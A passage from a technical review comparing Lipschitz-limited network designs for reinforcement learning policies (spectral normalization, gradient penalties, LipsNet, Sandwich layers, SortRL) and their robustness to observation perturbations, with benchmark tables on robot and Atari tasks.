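Limiting how much the action can change gives a useful limit on lost return only if L is very small. For a Hopper policy with a standard deviation of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, L would have to be below about 0.01 for the theoretical bound on lost return to be informative. Even matching the action bounds of trained SA-DDPG agents would be hard. Their average interval width on Hopper is 0.025, which a global limit could guarantee only with L ≈ 0.05. Those bounds cover only the states that SA-DDPG visited, and its policy may be much steeper elsewhere.

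### Why the product of layer norms is too large

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, note that computing the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network. Practical methods therefore limit an upper bound on the constant. The simplest bound is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. This works because a matrix's spectral norm is the most it can lengthen a vector by, as a factor, and common activation functions never enlarge the difference between two inputs.

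The product equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5, and the second multiplies the results by 0.5 and 3. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9. But each input is multiplied by only 1.5 in total, so the true constant is at most 1.5. Activation functions add to the error. For ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the small network that also gave loose interval bounds, the product is 2, but the slope never exceeds 1.

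Spectral normalization enforces the product bound directly. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training, and a fixed scale factor then sets L. This takes little computation, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one, but the policy usually ends up much smoother than intended. When Barbara and colleagues trained Pong agents this way, the steepest response they could find by gradient ascent was about 6 with a nominal limit of 20, and 1.1 with a limit of 5. A search can miss the steepest point, but the same search found responses much closer to the nominal limit for tighter methods.

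### Penalizing the gradient

Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP), a method developed for humanoid robots, penalizes the gradient of the policy network with respect to the observation and leaves the network's architecture unchanged. For a stochastic policy, the penalty uses the gradient of log π(a|s).

In the simplest case, this penalty is nearly the same as SA-PPO's. Take a single observation coordinate and a Gaussian policy whose mean μ has slope m and whose standard deviation σ is constant. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the observation is (a − μ)·m/σ², and its square averages m²/σ² over the policy's own actions. Within a small ball of radius ε, the worst KL divergence is ½·(m·ε/σ)², which is m²/σ² multiplied by ½ε². A noisier policy therefore lowers both penalties.

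The gradient penalty and the search differ when the slope changes inside the ball. The penalty depends only on the slope at the true state, so it misses a steep drop near the ball's edge that a search might find. With many coordinates, the penalty also adds up the squared slopes instead of finding the combination of errors that does the most damage.

According to Kobayashi and Yamanaka, LCP works with any reinforcement learning algorithm but requires second-order derivatives, because training differentiates a loss that already contains a gradient. This takes extra computation and memory. Spectral normalization avoids that overhead, and humanoid researchers have tried it as a replacement.

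### Limits that differ by direction

A robot may need to hold its height firmly but give way when someone pushes it sideways, and a single Lipschitz limit cannot specify both. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) therefore sets separate limits for different directions, derived from the stiffness the task requires.

In their robot, the policy outputs a target position for each joint, and a low-level controller pulls the joint towards it with stiffness K. If someone pushes the joint, the policy observes the new position and may move the target. For one joint, the resulting stiffness is

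K · (1 − α · J)

where J is the change in the policy's output per unit of joint movement and α is a scale factor of 0.25. If the policy does not react, J is 0 and the stiffness is K. With J = 2, the target follows the joint halfway and the stiffness falls to K/2. With J = −2, it rises to 1.5·K.

An ordinary limit on the size of J can only bring the stiffness closer to K. The method of He and Nakamura instead penalizes stiffness above a chosen ceiling, which can be lower than K. But a ceiling of K/2 requires J to be at least 1/2, so the policy has to react strongly to the joint's observed position. If a sensor misreports the angle by 0.1, the target moves by at least 0.05. A limit on stiffness therefore does not limit sensitivity to false observations, and may even increase it.

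The experiments tested how the Unitree G1 humanoid handled physical disturbances. When a 2.5 kg weight was dropped on a rope from the robot's hand, the hand oscillated for 1.2 seconds with the limits and 2.4 seconds without them. On soft pads, the body's rotation fluctuated about half as much with the limits. The baseline was weak because He and Nakamura had removed its penalty on jerky actions and reduced its other smoothness rewards to a tenth.

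The limits are also soft, meaning they can be exceeded. With a ceiling of 200 newtons per metre at the hand, the displacement under a constant load implied a stiffness of about 400. In simulated walking, the directional limits reduced action jitter from 4.13 to between 3.03 and 3.19, on the paper's scale, while a single limit reduced it to 3.52. According to the text, the directional limits used more energy than the single limit, but the averages in the paper's table are slightly lower, between 4.77 and 4.99 compared with 5.09. Energy use varied too much between episodes to firmly support either claim. None of the tests perturbed the robot's observations.

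### Networks that learn a local limit

*LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) attributes fluctuating actions to the high Lipschitz constant of policy networks. The network computes the gradient of its output at the current observation, then rescales the output so that the gradient's size matches a learned coefficient. If the gradient's size is 8 and the coefficient is 2, the output shrinks to a quarter. Training penalizes large coefficients, but the coefficient can vary with the state, so the policy can remain steep where the task requires it.

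The rescaling controls the slope at one observation, not across the whole ball around it. The scale factor varies with the slope, and in a ReLU network the slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, if the raw output is 1 at a point where its slope changes from 1 to 3, dividing by the slope makes the output jump from 1 to 1/3. LipsNet also has to compute a gradient for every action, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka consider poorly suited to real-time control on small onboard computers.

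In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved this work into training by penalizing the gradient there. They also added a filter layer that splits the observations into frequencies and learns which ones to suppress. They tested the network in simulation and on a small real vehicle.

An independent comparison found mixed results for LipsNet++. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced CATS, gave both methods the same tuning budget. The table shows the return without noise before the slash and with the strongest random noise after it.

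| Task | No smoothing | LipsNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 / 1,343 | 1,878 / 1,228 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 / 1,114 | 2,570 / 1,384 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,510 / 1,652 | 2,344 / 2,109 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 4,189 / 2,902 | 4,419 / 3,692 |

LipsNet++ kept between 54% and 90% of its return under noise, a larger share than the unsmoothed agent in every row. But with PPO, its return without noise was much lower than the unsmoothed agent's, and on Hopper it did worse than that agent even under the strongest noise. LipsNet++ beat CATS only on Walker2d with SAC under the strongest noise. On Hopper, CATS was about as insensitive to noise as LipsNet++ but did not lose return, so low sensitivity alone does not explain LipsNet++'s loss.

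### Limits built into the architecture

Other networks satisfy a Lipschitz limit for any parameter values. An almost-orthogonal (AOL) layer rescales its weight matrix to keep the spectral norm at or below 1. A Cayley layer uses a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix, which rotates its input without stretching or shrinking it. Orthogonality avoids much of the slack in the product bound, because no layer shrinks a direction that another stretches.

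Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer limits two weight matrices and the activation function between them as one unit, so individual matrices can have a spectral norm above 1 as long as the combination stays within the limit. A limit of 1.5 would allow the pair of layers described earlier, whose spectral norms have a product of 9 but whose true Lipschitz constant is at most 1.5. The construction can represent every network that satisfies the tightest efficiently computable bound known at the time. After training, the network can be converted back into an ordinary one, so the method adds no computation when the agent acts.

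Barbara and colleagues first tested Sandwich policies on a pendulum that has to swing up and balance. The best policy for this task switches abruptly between pushing left and right. With L = 4, the return was −157, compared with −153 for an unlimited network. They then attacked both policies by differentiating through the simulator to find the observation errors that most reduced the return. With errors of length up to 0.11, the unlimited policy could not keep the pendulum upright, while the limited policy kept it upright with only a wobble. The limited policy's output could change by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44, on a torque range from −1 to 1. Reducing the limit to 3 made performance worse even without an attack.

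The same team compared four architectures against a plain convolutional network on Pong, training each four times with PPO. The last three columns show how large a disturbance had to be, on average, to make the agent lose the game. The ℓ2 attack limits the total length of the disturbance, and the per-pixel attack limits the change to each pixel separately.

| Network | Limit L | Steepest response found | Clean score | Random noise | ℓ2 attack | Per-pixel attack |
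|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 20 | 6.1 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The Sandwich network with L = 10 withstood ℓ2 attacks more than ten times as large as those the plain network could, with almost no loss in clean score. Spectral normalization produced either an agent that could not play or one that was hardly more robust than the plain network.

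The Lipschitz constant alone does not determine robustness, however. At L = 100, the Sandwich and spectrally normalized networks had almost the same steepest response, but the Sandwich agent played better and withstood an ℓ2 attack twice as large. For discrete actions, robustness depends on how fast the action scores change compared with the gaps between them. Doubling every score doubles the Lipschitz constant but leaves the preferred action the same at every observation.

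The gain against per-pixel attacks was smaller, about a factor of five, as expected from a limit in the ℓ2 norm. The noise levels suggest that the paper measures brightness from 0 to 255. If so, the best Sandwich agent began to lose when an attack changed each pixel by about two levels. Under a gradient attack, SA-DQN trained with bounds still had a perfect score at three levels, and RADIAL-DQN still had one at five. The comparison is rough because the training algorithms, game versions and attacks differed, but it gives no sign that the Lipschitz limit protects better against per-pixel attacks.

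### A limit that matches the perturbation ball

SortRL, from *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, limits the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a network that scores discrete actions. Each unit in the network adds a learned offset to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum. The weights are fixed and add up to at most 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the absolute values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.4 + 0.125 · 0.2 = 0.575. If each input changes by at most ε, each sorted value also changes by at most ε, and so does the output. The same bound holds for the whole network, regardless of the number of layers.

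Each action's score can then change by at most ε inside the perturbation ball. The best score can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε, so the preferred action cannot change if the gap between the two scores is larger than 2ε. At ε = 5/255, a gap of 0.04 is enough. One ordinary forward pass therefore gives the action and a certificate for it, without the interval bounds that other methods need.

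Training is less convenient. Every layer's output is non-negative at first, so offsets build up unless training subtracts each layer's average, and in reinforcement learning that average drifts as the agent meets new observations. SortRL therefore first trains an ordinary agent and records its choices, in 100,000 states for the video games. The new network then learns to imitate those choices, much like the student network in RS-DQN. A second loss term widens the gap between the best and second-best scores in states where the student agrees with its teacher but the gap is still too small. The emphasis shifts from imitation to robustness as training proceeds.

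This is the most direct comparison between a Lipschitz-limited network and smoothness penalties. The table gives the clean return and, after the slash, the return under a ten-step gradient attack at 5/255.

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.0 / 27.7 | 33.2 / 29.1 | 31.2 / 21.1 | 33.9 / 33.9 |
| RoadRunner | 45,870 / 3,350 | 44,495 / 23,820 | 44,156 / 3,490 | 43,697 / 40,905 |
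| BankHeist | 1,238 / 1,130 | 1,350 / 1,183 | 1,220 / 1,094 | 1,324 / 1,318 |
| Pong | 21 / −19.8 | 21 / 21 | 21 / −20.7 | 21 / 21 |

SortRL kept almost all of its return except on RoadRunner, where it kept 94%. On Freeway, it scored 27.2 at 20/255 in a test with additional gradient attacks, compared with 21.2 for a RADIAL agent trained with the staged curriculum. In Jumper, one of the games with computer-generated levels, it scored 9.1 at 5/255 on the training levels, compared with 6.8 for RADIAL-PPO.

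The comparison favours SortRL somewhat. Most of the other agents had trained for perturbations of 1/255, and the figures for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN match those Oikarinen and colleagues had published, so the SortRL researchers probably did not retrain these two agents. The tests also left out trained attackers such as PA-AD, which had greatly reduced RADIAL-DQN's return on RoadRunner. This omission matters less at 1/255, because the network certified at least 99.69% of SortRL's actions in each game. The paper's main results do not include the percentage of certified actions at 5/255.

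### The three families side by side

The table splits Lipschitz limits into two rows, because a gradient penalty offers no more of a guarantee than an action-smoothing penalty does.

| Family | What is bounded | Over which states | Guaranteed or encouraged | Added cost | Evidence under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case penalties (SA-PPO, SA-DQN, RADIAL) | Largest change in the action distribution, or in the ranking of actions, inside the ball | States sampled in training | Encouraged; a convex relaxation can certify single states afterwards | Training takes about twice as long for simulated robots and about three times as long for SA-DQN on Atari | Learned attackers on four robot tasks; SA-PPO kept 20% to 44% of its clean return |
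| Action-smoothing penalties (CAPS, L2C2, ASAP, CATS) | Average change between successive or neighbouring states | Visited states and, in some methods, random neighbours | Encouraged | Low; CATS added about 20% to training time | None; tests used random noise and real robots |
| Lipschitz limits, gradient penalty (LCP, LipsNet++) | Slope of the policy | States sampled in training | Encouraged | Second-order derivatives in training | None; tests used random noise, physical disturbances and real robots |
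| Lipschitz limits, built in (spectral normalization, Sandwich, SortRL) | Ratio of output change to input change | All observations | Guaranteed for the network's output, but not for the return | Slower learning under tight limits; SortRL also needs a trained teacher | Gradient attacks on Atari; return-minimizing attack on a pendulum |

The largest gap is in continuous control. Barbara and colleagues did not include SA-PPO or RADIAL in their tests, SortRL handles only discrete actions, and the humanoid experiments did not attack the observations. None of these papers compares a policy with a built-in limit to SA-PPO on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant, where the learned attackers have done the most damage. An ℓ∞ limit would be especially interesting there, because at ε = 0.075 the action could shift by at most 0.075·L for both Hopper and Humanoid. The papers do not test whether a network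 with a useful L could still control a robot with 376 observation coordinates.
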